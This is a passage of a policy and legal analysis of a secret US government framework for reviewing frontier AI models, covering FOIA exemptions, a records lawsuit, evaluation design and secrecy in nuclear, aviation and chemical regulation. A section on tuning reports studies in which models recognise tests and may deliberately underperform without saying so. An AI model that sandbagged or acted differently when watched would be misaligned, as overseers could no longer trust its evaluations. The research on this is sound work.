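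The section of the export statute that supplied the letter's first legal ground requires public notice and comment when officials identify emerging technologies. It also lets officials impose interim controls, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence. Congress seems to have expected such letters to accompany a public process rather than replace it.

None of this exempts the framework under Executive Order 14409, which officials did not set up as an export control. The government could avoid most of the Administrative Procedure Act by bringing model reviews under the export statute, but it would then have difficulty arguing that the reviews were voluntary.

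### Voluntary cooperation or pressure

The government's simplest answer to demands for publication is that developers can decline the review. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and CBS News noted in August that the order heavily stressed voluntary cooperation. On September 29, Trump promised not to limit AI development and said that companies "have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

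Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* supports this view with a different argument. It accepts that secret tests for drugs or cars would inspire no confidence, but argues that AI evaluation is too immature for officials to be hiding a real safety standard. If, as it suggests, the framework mainly gives the government a head start in learning what new models can do, including for its own cyber operations, then the framework is more like an intelligence briefing than a regulation.

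However, paragraph (a)(1) requires agencies to publish their informal procedures whether or not anyone has to use them. A developer cannot sensibly volunteer for a process it knows nothing about, and some companies outside the August 4 meeting reportedly hesitated for that reason. Whether the framework is voluntary matters more for the bar on adverse effects, which protects a developer only if officials use the unpublished framework against it.

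A developer that wants to challenge the framework in court under the Administrative Procedure Act must usually show "final agency action". *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) requires that the agency has finished making its decision and that the decision determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The framework meets the first condition, since officials announced that it was complete, but the second is an obstacle to the developer's challenge.

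*National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005) favours the government. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had recommended a method for surveying land in southern California for a rare butterfly before anyone built there. Builders said they had no real choice but to use it. The appeals court in Washington found no final agency action because a landowner who skipped the survey had broken no law, and the same is true of an AI developer that skips a model review.

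An official finding about a particular case can be final even if it orders nobody to do anything. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps had told a company that wanted to mine peat in Minnesota that its land contained federally protected waters. The opposite finding would have shielded the company from government enforcement for five years, and the Supreme Court held that losing this protection was a legal consequence. A designation under Executive Order 14409 resembles the Corps' finding, but a developer gains no such protection if officials decide its model is not covered, since the Commerce Department could still restrict the model the next day.

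Courts also look at how agencies apply their guidance. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the appeals court in Washington set aside guidance that the Environmental Protection Agency called non-binding, because agency officials treated it as binding when they reviewed state permits. If the Commerce Department began sending export letters to developers that declined a review, a court could treat the framework as binding too, although the exemption for export controls would complicate the case.

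De Mooy argues that the process has rested on government pressure and on the companies' likely judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She cites the shutdown of Anthropic's models and the gated launch of GPT-5.6. The reported terms also suggest that taking part is burdensome, since a company in a close race would not lightly give up its best model for a month. Drawing on press accounts, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) describes a 30-day review in which the model is kept in a high-security environment, officials log all access, and even the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.

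The Anthropic letter is clear evidence of coercion, since it imposed a licence requirement and threatened prosecution, but it is weaker evidence about the framework, which did not yet exist. The government was reacting to a reported jailbreak and, according to one anonymous account, had already tested Fable 5, so it was probably not punishing a refusal to cooperate. But other developers learned from the letter what the government could do at ninety minutes' notice, and the request to OpenAI came two weeks later.

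The Supreme Court explained how to distinguish a request from a threat in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, had urged insurers to stop doing business with the gun lobby. The association alleged that in a private meeting she had offered Lloyd's, the insurance market, leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing so. The Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that officials may try to persuade, but they violate the First Amendment if their conduct, in context, conveys a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered four factors that lower courts use: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

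For GPT-5.6, the second factor clearly points towards coercion, because the government had just used its export powers against a direct competitor. The other factors are uncertain. OpenAI described a request, not a threat, and nobody has published the messages in which officials made it. The company may also have had its own reasons to agree, such as testing the model with friendly customers or keeping a major client happy. The rule in *Vullo* also protects only speech, and no court has settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

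On the public evidence, a developer that challenged the framework as a disguised licensing system would probably fail to show final agency action. None of the critics mentioned here identifies a company that suffered for declining a review. The developer's case would be stronger if the withheld messages contained a warning about export controls, or if officials had told a developer that it could not launch without their approval.

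### Exemptions and working law

The Act's nine exemptions apply to the publication duties as well as to requests. *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) concerned the Federal Reserve's monetary policy instructions, which the bank published about a month late. The Supreme Court held that the bank could delay publication if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary or commercial interests. So if an exemption applies to the AI threshold, the government does not have to publish the threshold in the Federal Register, and the bar on adverse effects does not protect a developer.

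Exemption 1, which covers classified information, is the natural ground for withholding the NSA's test tasks, and would also cover the threshold if officials have classified it. According to a Colorado decision in the US Courts collection, judges review an agency's refusal afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and require the agency to justify it. But in national security cases, they usually accept a plausible explanation from the officials responsible.

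Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The deliberative process privilege, for example, lets officials exchange advice and drafts before a decision without worrying about how they will look in public. It does not cover an agency's "working law", meaning the rules and reasons the agency actually applies.

The Supreme Court made that distinction in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decided which complaints against employers and unions to prosecute, and sent regional offices memoranda explaining those decisions. The Court held that the board had to release memoranda that ended a case, because they were final decisions, but could withhold those that sent a case forward, because they were only a step towards a later decision. By this reasoning, an NSA memorandum concluding that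 a model falls below the threshold would be working law, because the matter ends there. A memorandum that sends a model into the 30-day review is a less clear case, but it does settle whether the model is covered.

Whether a document is protected as a draft depends on how the agency treats it. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court protected draft opinions about the effect of power station cooling systems on wildlife from disclosure because the agency still regarded them as tentative. It added that an agency could not protect a decision it treated as final by calling it a draft. However, a document's status as working law defeats only the claim that it is deliberative, not the claim that it is classified.

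Exemption 7(E) covers law enforcement techniques, and guidelines whose disclosure could help people circumvent the law. That risk of circumvention resembles the worry that developers would train their models to score just below a published threshold. But the exemption applies only to records compiled for law enforcement purposes. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI’s Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) argues that even the FBI cannot assume all its records meet this condition. Applying the exemption to a test of a commercial product that has broken no law would be hard to justify.

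For thirty years, many courts let agencies withhold internal rules under Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act if publishing them would help people evade regulation. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) by limiting the exemption to personnel matters. If the government wants to keep an AI threshold secret because companies might game it, it now has to classify the threshold, bring it under the exemption for law enforcement records, or persuade Congress to pass a statute allowing it to be withheld.

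### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, four days after the White House said the framework was complete, Protect Democracy sent records requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the participation terms, legal basis and participants of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which officials and companies coordinate repairs to software flaws.

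The group requested expedited processing, which the Act allows for organisations that mainly spread information and can show an urgent need to inform the public. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Commerce and the Treasury did not answer within the Act's ten-day limit, and the science office asked for the request in another form.

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. It asked for an injunction requiring them to release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. It argued that new models appear every few weeks, so the government could apply the framework to several of them before an ordinary request produced any records. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House held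 that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that security tests could contain classified information.

The suit seeks what Protect Democracy regards as the unclassified part of the framework: its text, its terms, its participants, and how officials grant or refuse access to models. Protect Democracy told the court that the classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds were "not the subject of these requests". Of the five layers, a complete victory might reveal whom the framework covers and perhaps more about the kind of capability it measures, but not the number or the test.

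Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, a small company that makes drafting software for litigation lawyers. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Rothrock (2026) told the court that he was in the middle of four large projects on June 12 when he discovered that Fable 5 had stopped working. Two of his engineers were also using it. Legion went without the model for 18 days. It filed the customer lawsuit against the export letter mentioned in earlier sections, and dropped the case after the government withdrew the letter.

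Rothrock mainly objects to now having to plan "under criteria I cannot read". Legion tunes its software to a particular model's behaviour, and changing models delays development by weeks. He has to decide whether to move engineers from new features to a backup system that could run on several models. He calls this a significant investment for a company of Legion's size, and whether it is prudent or wasteful depends on what can trigger a suspension. His developers are in Canada, so he also wants to know whether officials might again restrict access by nationality.

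If the criteria had been published, Legion might have known before the June suspension that the model was at risk and built on two suppliers, though it would still have lost Fable 5, its best development tool. Rothrock also says that GPT-5.5, which had the same reported capability, stayed available. A published rule would have let him see whether officials had a reason for the difference. He has a commercial interest in uninterrupted access, although he says he does not oppose careful reviews and has no financial stake in the records case.

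In September the two sides reached an agreement, and in a status report on September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things. These were the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The 132 almost entirely blacked-out pages came out that month. Then, on October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies that it would withhold everything else it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the grounds:

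| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presented the refusal as coming despite the September agreement. But an agency that agrees on which records to search for does not normally have to give up its exemptions, so the government did not necessarily break that agreement.

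Exemption 1 is the government's strongest ground for withholding the framework. But a White House official called the framework unclassified on August 3, before the request arrived on August 7. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a document after someone has requested it only if they consider it individually and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. If the document was already classified in July, the government will have to explain the official's remark, and perhaps also how it shared the contents with companies on August 4. ONCD's claim of "grave damage" also does not quite match any of the three classification levels, which require "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret, "serious" damage for Secret and "damage" for Confidential.

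The claim under Exemption 5 looks weaker. Officials finished the framework and began reviewing models under it, so it is working law rather than deliberation. The exemption also covers only documents within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers that an agency exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and each has an interest in its terms.

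ONCD also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents. A district judge in Washington rejected a similar claim in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013). The government had circulated a presidential directive on foreign aid widely among agencies but refused to release it, and the judge objected to governing by "secret law". Her decision does not bind other judges, but the White House has discussed the AI framework with private companies, and in that respect has shared it more widely than the directive.

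Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information that another statute protects, and ONCD chose the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It does not obviously cover rules that officials wrote themselves or a list of approved customers. The list fits better under Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, because ONCD says it derives the trusted partners from customer lists that companies submitted. But the government itself decides which partners to clear, and a court might require it to release information about those decisions without the names.

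The draft executive order is the only record the government cites for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so the claim of attorney-client privilege is serious. *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026) describes a Cato Institute researcher's four-year effort to obtain a Justice Department analysis, ordered by President Biden, of whether a digital dollar would need new legislation. The department cited the deliberative process and attorney-client privileges, and the lawsuit ended in dismissal in late 2026. Protect Democracy may also never see the legal advice, but the government would still have to name its legal authority if a developer challenged a decision in court.

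Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these claims by early November. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the narrowed request covered them. If the case continues, the government will have to defend each exemption with sworn statements. The judge could then read the seven-page framework in private, and would have to decide whether officials could release part of it, such as the instructions for submitting a model, even if they properly classified the rest.

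## Which parts of an AI evaluation need to be secret

A judge who considers releasing part of a secret document has to ask what that part would reveal. Publishing an AI evaluation could do harm in four ways. The tasks can enter the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A developer that knows the threshold can tune a model to stay just below it. Attackers may learn from the tasks, and foreign governments may learn from the test what the state's own hackers can do. These risks come mainly from publishing the tasks, and officials could publish some other parts of an evaluation at almost no risk.

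### Tasks in the training data

Developers train models on text from much of the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem called contamination. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model to memorise 200 published science questions. The model then answered all of them correctly, while a much stronger model scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and the stronger one 81%.

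*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four models that Chinese companies had released to the public. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the official answers. Baidu's model reproduced 96% of a well-known programming test, in one case including a typing error from the original. Its average score was the highest of the four, at 85.2, but fell to the lowest, at 68.6, when the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong. That correction is severe, because the model might have solved some of those items unaided. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so public tests do not always leak on this scale.

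The same researchers gave coding agents 89 tasks from a public benchmark, then altered versions of those tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the altered ones. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found a similar gap when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests. It trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on a public coding benchmark (74% to 79%) and by 16 points on a coding test that CAISI had kept private (44% to 60%). Contamination is only one possible explanation, since the two coding tests measure different skills and DeepSeek chose which benchmarks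 to report.

Contamination may matter less to people who only want to know which model is better. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 mostly older models performed on original and reworded questions. The models ranked almost identically on both versions, and none moved more than three places. The researchers concluded that contamination had raised most scores by similar amounts. This doesn't help with capability thresholds, because officials compare each model with a fixed number, and a general rise in scores pushes more models over it.

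In a test of hacking ability, leaked tasks would therefore tend to make models look more dangerous than they are. Officials would review some models unnecessarily, which is expensive for developers but does little harm to the public.

### Tuning a model to the threshold

Officials have no reason to object if a developer stays below the threshold by building a weaker model. Guynn's *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing* makes a similar point about banks, using the example of cars that average 74.9 where the speed limit is 75. The difference between gaming that limit and complying with it is mostly one of wording.

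Tuning does harm when it lowers the score without reducing the danger. A developer could weaken a model only on the kind of task tested, or split an ability among several models that each stay below the threshold. De Mooy warns that important capabilities increasingly emerge from systems of interacting models, which a review of single models could miss. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes a discouraging precedent from banking, a fully published test that never exposed the huge capital shortfall of the US government-sponsored mortgage companies.

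A model that can tell when it is being tested makes tuning easier, because it can behave one way for officials and another for customers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of chats and coding sessions came from tests (413 records) or real use (333 records). Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These figures probably overstate what models notice unprompted, since the researchers asked them directly. Many of the tests were also public, so a classified test might be harder to recognise.

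A model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform on it, and it does not always mention that it has noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos Preview wrote 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, while its internal activity pointed to unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time.

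Secrecy keeps a model from recognising tasks it saw in training, but a new task can still look artificial. Officials would also have to make the tasks realistic and, as Apollo Research argues, examine the model's internal activity during the test.

### Help for attackers and foreign governments

Some test questions are dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, addresses this problem for biology in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It recommends publishing the field, the general method and an example question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. It recommends sharing fully specified threat scenarios only with trusted experts, and private datasets and specific model weaknesses only with the few people who need them.

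How far this reasoning applies to hacking depends on how officials build the test. If a task is based on an unrepaired flaw in real software, an attacker who reads it learns exactly where to look. The attacker would learn much less from a flaw officials planted in an imaginary company's network, and many existing tests reuse competition puzzles whose solutions are already online.

The tasks could also reveal the state's own capabilities. Hickok (2026) criticizes the American framework in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A threshold could be revealing too. If the NSA set it at the level of its own best operators and said so, a foreign service could run a public model of about that strength to learn how skilled those operators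 are.

Officials already use AI evaluations to select models for review, and if the tests are immature, they are more likely to contain mistakes that outsiders could catch. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends that the design, scoring and difficulty of such evaluations be clear and ideally open to inspection. Semafor does consider the field immature, and compares it to aviation in the 1920s, when people could fly but had not yet learned from enough accidents to write good safety rules. Officials may therefore have little worth publishing, since evaluators keep changing their methods and a number published in August might be obsolete by December. But if the methods are as primitive as Semafor suggests, they also contain less that a foreign government would want to know.

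### What each layer would give away

The table applies the four risks to the five layers and lists the tasks and the scoring rules in separate rows because they differ so much.

| Layer | Inflated scores | Tuning | Help for attackers | Clues about the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule's existence and whom it covers | No | Hardly | No | No |
| 2. The kind of capability measured | No | A little | Only if it names targets | Only if it names targets |
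| 3. The threshold value | No | Yes | No | Only if tied to the state's own skill |
| 4a. The test tasks | Yes | Yes | Often | Often |
| 4b. The scoring rules and test conditions | No | Some | Rarely | Rarely |
| 5. The result for a given model | No | Some, by hinting at the threshold | If it exposes a weakness | Rarely |

The Cato Institute argues that officials could safely publish the definition of a covered model, the meaning of "state of the art" and the evaluation criteria. It would restrict only information that could help attackers. This seems right for the definition and the meaning of "state of the art". Stating that the framework covers closed-source models at the state of the art, and explaining that phrase, does not help an attacker.

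AI companies already publish what kinds of capability worry them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that their biological thresholds are typically based on nearly the same question, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological threats. American officials could be equally specific about hacking by saying whether they measure finding a flaw, exploiting it or running a whole attack. They should not name a particular make of power-station controller, since that would point to a suspected weakness. A developer might neglect the published skills and build up others, but officials could add those to the list.

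Cato's third item, the evaluation criteria, is too broad because it could include the threshold value, which developers can tune their models to meet, and even the tasks, which officials have good reason to hide.

Officials can hide the tasks and still explain the test. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested models on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote 19 programs from scratch and kept them private, because a model that recognises a program can skip much of the work. But the paper explains what kinds of program they are, how long they are, what a model must do with each and how the scoring works, and it reports the results.

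Those results illustrate why developers need to know the test conditions. Under the standard conditions, with safeguards on and a limited budget, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the programs' variants. In a separate trial without safeguards or a budget limit, the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% at least once in four attempts. The conditions explain only part of this gap, because the models also differ.

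Secret scoring rules also make errors harder to find. In an early version of one program, the team left the name of a hidden feature in readable text, and an agent found the feature by searching for words instead of analysing the program. The team caught this by auditing its own test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets and applies the American standard, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Publishing the scoring rules would expose some errors, though not those in the secret tasks.

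In May, CAISI published hacking scores of 71% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for DeepSeek V4 on the same benchmark, so the government evidently did not consider an overall score dangerous to publish at the time. But if a report shows that a model on sale will write a particular exploit, officials have good reason to withhold the report until the developer has fixed the problem. The developer needs to see its own result in either case.

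### Publishing the threshold value

The threshold is the hardest part to decide on because publishing it helps honest developers plan but also helps dishonest ones tune their models to pass. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses a mathematical model to analyse a similar conflict in bank regulation. In the model, a regulator that reveals how it measures risk encourages banks to buy assets whose risk the method underestimates. If the regulator hides the method, banks avoid some socially beneficial investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can sometimes keep the method secret and reassure banks by making the test easier to pass.

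That reassurance works only if the banks know that the pass mark has moved. The argument therefore supports hiding the measurement method more than hiding the threshold. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), by the two economists, adds that revealing the test is better than hiding it if banks differ greatly and must all meet one pass mark. AI developers also differ greatly. A large company can survive a month's delay that might ruin a start-up, so a secret threshold would make the start-up more cautious. The comparison is loose, however, because a bank that fails a stress test faces different consequences from a developer whose model goes to review.

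Officials could publish a range for the threshold instead of its exact value. In the earlier invented example, the threshold was 60 and the developer's estimate of its own score had an error of 8 points. The outcome was in doubt over about 21 points if the developer knew the threshold and 37 if it did not. If officials say only that the threshold lies between 55 and 65, and every value is equally likely, the standard deviation is 10/√12, or about 2.9 points. Combining the two errors gives √(8² + 2.9²), or about 8.5 points, which leaves the outcome in doubt over roughly 22 points. The range preserves nearly all the predictability because the developer is much less certain of its own model's score than of the threshold.

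Publishing a range would not stop developers from tuning their models, but a cautious developer would have to stay below 55 instead of 60. This would give officials a five-point margin against models that are slightly more dangerous than their scores suggest.

Using new tasks for each review would make precise tuning even harder. In the invented test of 40 simulated networks, a model crosses the threshold by taking control of 12. Suppose officials build 40 new, equally difficult networks each time, and a developer tunes its model to take control of 11 on average. The model would still cross the threshold about 42% of the time by chance. To reduce that risk below 5%, the developer would have to tune the model to an average of about 7. But chance would also affect honest developers' results, and two equally capable models could fall on different sides of the threshold. Testing on more networks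 would reduce this problem.

Fresh tasks take a lot of work to make. Spence and colleagues needed more than 5,000 hours of expert work for 19 programs and the tools around them, or over 260 hours per program. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) updates its test with newly published text, which other people write anyway, but someone has to build realistic company networks with unknown flaws specifically for a test.

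Publishing worked examples reveals less of a secret test. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, keeps its test private and releases sample questions that are not in it. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) goes further, publishing 615 reasoning problems and keeping 205 others private, so that a gap between a model's two scores would point to contamination. An agency could likewise let developers practise on a few public networks, then test their models on private ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that samples of test material were a weak point in all the developers' reports it examined, so companies have not set a good precedent.

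Examples can also encourage copying. Leitner and Williams worried that if a regulator showed how it would rate some hypothetical loan portfolios, too many banks would copy those portfolios. Developers might similarly copy the profile of any model that officials described as safely below the threshold. Sample tasks carry less of this risk than sample verdicts, because a developer still has to find out how its own model performs.

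The tuning argument is also weakest for companies that submit models often, since they can infer the threshold from the answers anyway. Officials who can refresh the tasks therefore lose little by publishing the exact threshold or a narrow range. If officials can produce only one fixed set of tasks, developers who submit often may learn how to lower a model's score, and with the exact threshold they would know how low it has to be. A wider range would then be safer.

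## Confidential technical standards in nuclear, aviation and bank regulation

Other American regulators have published only part of the requirements that nuclear plants, makers of airport scanners, chemical plants and large banks had to meet. In the first three industries, officials withheld the details to keep them from terrorists. The Federal Reserve withheld its methods from the banks themselves because it expected them to exploit what they learned. Officials could keep an AI threshold secret for either reason, and the reason affects whether developers should see it.

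### The attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop

The operator of an American nuclear power plant must be able to defend it against the attackers described in a "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description in its regulations, at 10 CFR 73.1. The attackers are well trained and willing to die. They may have help from an employee, attack in several groups through different entrances, bring a bomb by truck or boat, or attack the plant's computers. The regulation does not specify the number of attackers or the size of the bomb.

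The NRC gives operators those details as "safeguards information", a legal category for sensitive facts about nuclear security. Readers do not need a security clearance, but they must pass a background check and need the material for their work. In terms of the five layers, the public knows whom the rule covers and what kind of attack it concerns, while operators also know the equivalent of the threshold value. Operators need that value because, for example, the size of the truck bomb determines how far from the reactor they must put the barriers.

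Operators also get regular feedback. The NRC must approve each plant's security plan, and at least every three years it stages a mock attack there. The guards know that the exercise is coming but not which attack to expect. If the exercise exposes a weakness, the operator must correct it, usually while the plant keeps running.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC raised its requirements through unpublished orders to operators, as Senior Judge Hall (2009) recounts in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community group in California, sued because the NRC had changed the rule without the public procedure that the law requires. The suit ended when the NRC agreed to follow that procedure. In 2007 it published a revised description that updated the kinds of attack but still omitted the numbers.

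The two groups sued again because the new rule did not cover an attack by aircraft. Another campaign group had asked the NRC to require shields of steel beams and cables around reactors. The NRC answered that the rule covers only attackers that a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend" against, and that stopping aircraft was the government's job. In their brief, the two groups objected that the NRC had never explained how it decides what a private force can reasonably do.

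The federal appeals court in California ruled for the NRC in 2009. It noted that the NRC had deliberately left the standard undefined to keep its flexibility, and accepted this because the agency's reasoning was clear from earlier versions of the rule. The groups also complained that the NRC had relied on information they could not see. The court replied that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the NRC to withhold safeguards information, and that the Freedom of Information Act exempts material that another statute protects from disclosure.

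One of the three judges dissented on the aircraft issue. The studies in the public record all found that some plants might not withstand the impact of an airliner, and the only contrary evidence was engineering studies that the NRC cited in the rule. The dissenting judge thought the NRC should at least have discussed the contradiction, but agreed that it had not improperly withheld safeguards information. This kind of secrecy does little harm to operators, who see the restricted numbers, but more to people who live near a plant, because they cannot judge whether the numbers are high enough.

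The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was able to examine that question and reported in 2006 that the NRC had weakened some of its staff's proposals after operators commented on a draft. The GAO thought this made it look as if the NRC had based the standard on what the industry considered feasible rather than on what terrorists might do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also commented on a draft of the AI framework, but no auditor has yet reported what changed afterwards.

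### Airport scanners and unpublished European rules

American airport scanners must detect "the amounts, configurations, and types of explosive material" likely to destroy an airliner. Congress set this requirement by statute (49 U.S.C. 44913) after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, and required officials to consult outside scientists about the tests. The precise amounts are secret because a bomber who knew the smallest amount a scanner can detect could pack less.

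A government could not justify hiding an AI threshold merely by pointing out that it also hides scanners' detection limits, because knowing those limits helps an attacker, whereas knowing an AI threshold would not.

Manufacturers with approved staff can see the detection requirements. They take their machines to a government laboratory in New Jersey, which tests them with real explosives, and a company whose machine fails can improve it and try again. Manufacturers also need data on explosives to write detection software. The GAO found in 2011 that officials had struggled to provide this data, partly because some of the materials were dangerous to handle. AI developers would likewise need sample tasks as well as the threshold.

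The same audit found that officials had tightened the requirements in 2005 and 2010, while some scanners in use still worked only to the 1998 level. Passengers could not have discovered this, but auditors with access to the restricted standards could report it without revealing any amounts.

The European Union separates public rules from secret ones more formally in its current aviation security law, Regulation 300/2008. The European Commission must generally publish measures that directly affect passengers, but it may classify measures that contain sensitive security information. The EU adopted the regulation in 2008, the year before the Court of Justice decided *Heinrich*, the case about a secret list of items banned from cabin baggage. The regulation has applied in full since 2010.

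Passengers can therefore read in Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 which items they may not take on board. The list includes baseball bats and clubs but not tennis racquets. The same regulation requires scanners to raise an alarm at "specified" quantities of explosive, but the Commission put the detailed requirements in a separate decision that it sent to the member states without publishing it. EU law allows this because a decision addressed to named recipients takes effect when they receive it. National authorities then tell airports and manufacturers what they need to know.

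European test centres check new scanners against the unpublished requirements, and their coordinating body publishes the names of the machines that pass. An airport can therefore choose an approved scanner without knowing the detection limits. The equivalent for AI would be publishing favourable results (layer 5) while withholding the threshold.

Regulators can lose confidence in equipment they have approved. Some European airports had bought a new type of scanner that let passengers carry bottles larger than 100 millilitres. In the summer of 2024 the Commission reimposed the old limit at those airports from September 1, citing a temporary technical problem without describing it in detail. Airports that had invested early complained about the cost. In 2025 the Commission allowed larger bottles again for one approved make of scanner. Each rule change was public, but airports had no way to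 foresee that officials would restrict the use of scanners they had approved.

### Chemical plants and the hidden risk formula

The American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists, known as CFATS, most closely resembled the way officials now select AI models. The Department of Homeland Security published a list of dangerous chemicals with a threshold quantity for each. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a plant that held at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical had 60 days to complete an online survey. Officials then decided whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers, with the strictest security requirements for Tier 1.

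A plant manager could look up the quantities and tell whether the plant had to complete the survey. For security reasons, officials did not disclose the formula that converted the survey answers into a tier. The manager learned the plant's tier but could not reproduce the calculation, and so could not reliably tell whether storing less of a chemical would move the plant to a lower tier.

The head of security at the chemical company Dow told Congress in March 2013 that some companies had questioned their tiers, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Risk Assessment* (2013). Their doubts turned out to be reasonable, since the GAO reported that officials had placed about 3,500 plants in tiers since 2007 without fully assessing the method they used. The formula mostly measured how much damage an attack would do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Security*,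 it largely ignored how likely an attack was and how vulnerable the plant would be.

The department commissioned a review by outside experts and wrote a new formula. In 2017 it compared the old and new results for a sample of 8,000 surveys. Chemical Facility Security News (2017) reported that 51% of plants had changed tiers and only 35% had stayed in the same tier. Another 5% had become high-risk, 5% had stopped being high-risk, and officials did not account for the remaining 4%. Some plants may have moved because they gave new answers, but so many changes suggest that the old formula had put many plants in the wrong tier, so that some had presumably spent too much on security for years and others too little.

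Outside review improved the programme. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the new formula dealt with the auditors' earlier recommendations and most of the experts' findings. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, also checked the formula. Anderson (2019) told a Senate committee that the department had carried out eight of the GAO's ten recommendations for the programme by May 2019. But the audit that exposed the problem came six years after the programme began, and the formula stayed secret. Leaders of a House committee were still asking for more transparency in June 2023. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire the following month, and the survey is now "mothballed", according to Coyle's *ChemLock and Tiering*.

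### How stress tests set a bank's capital

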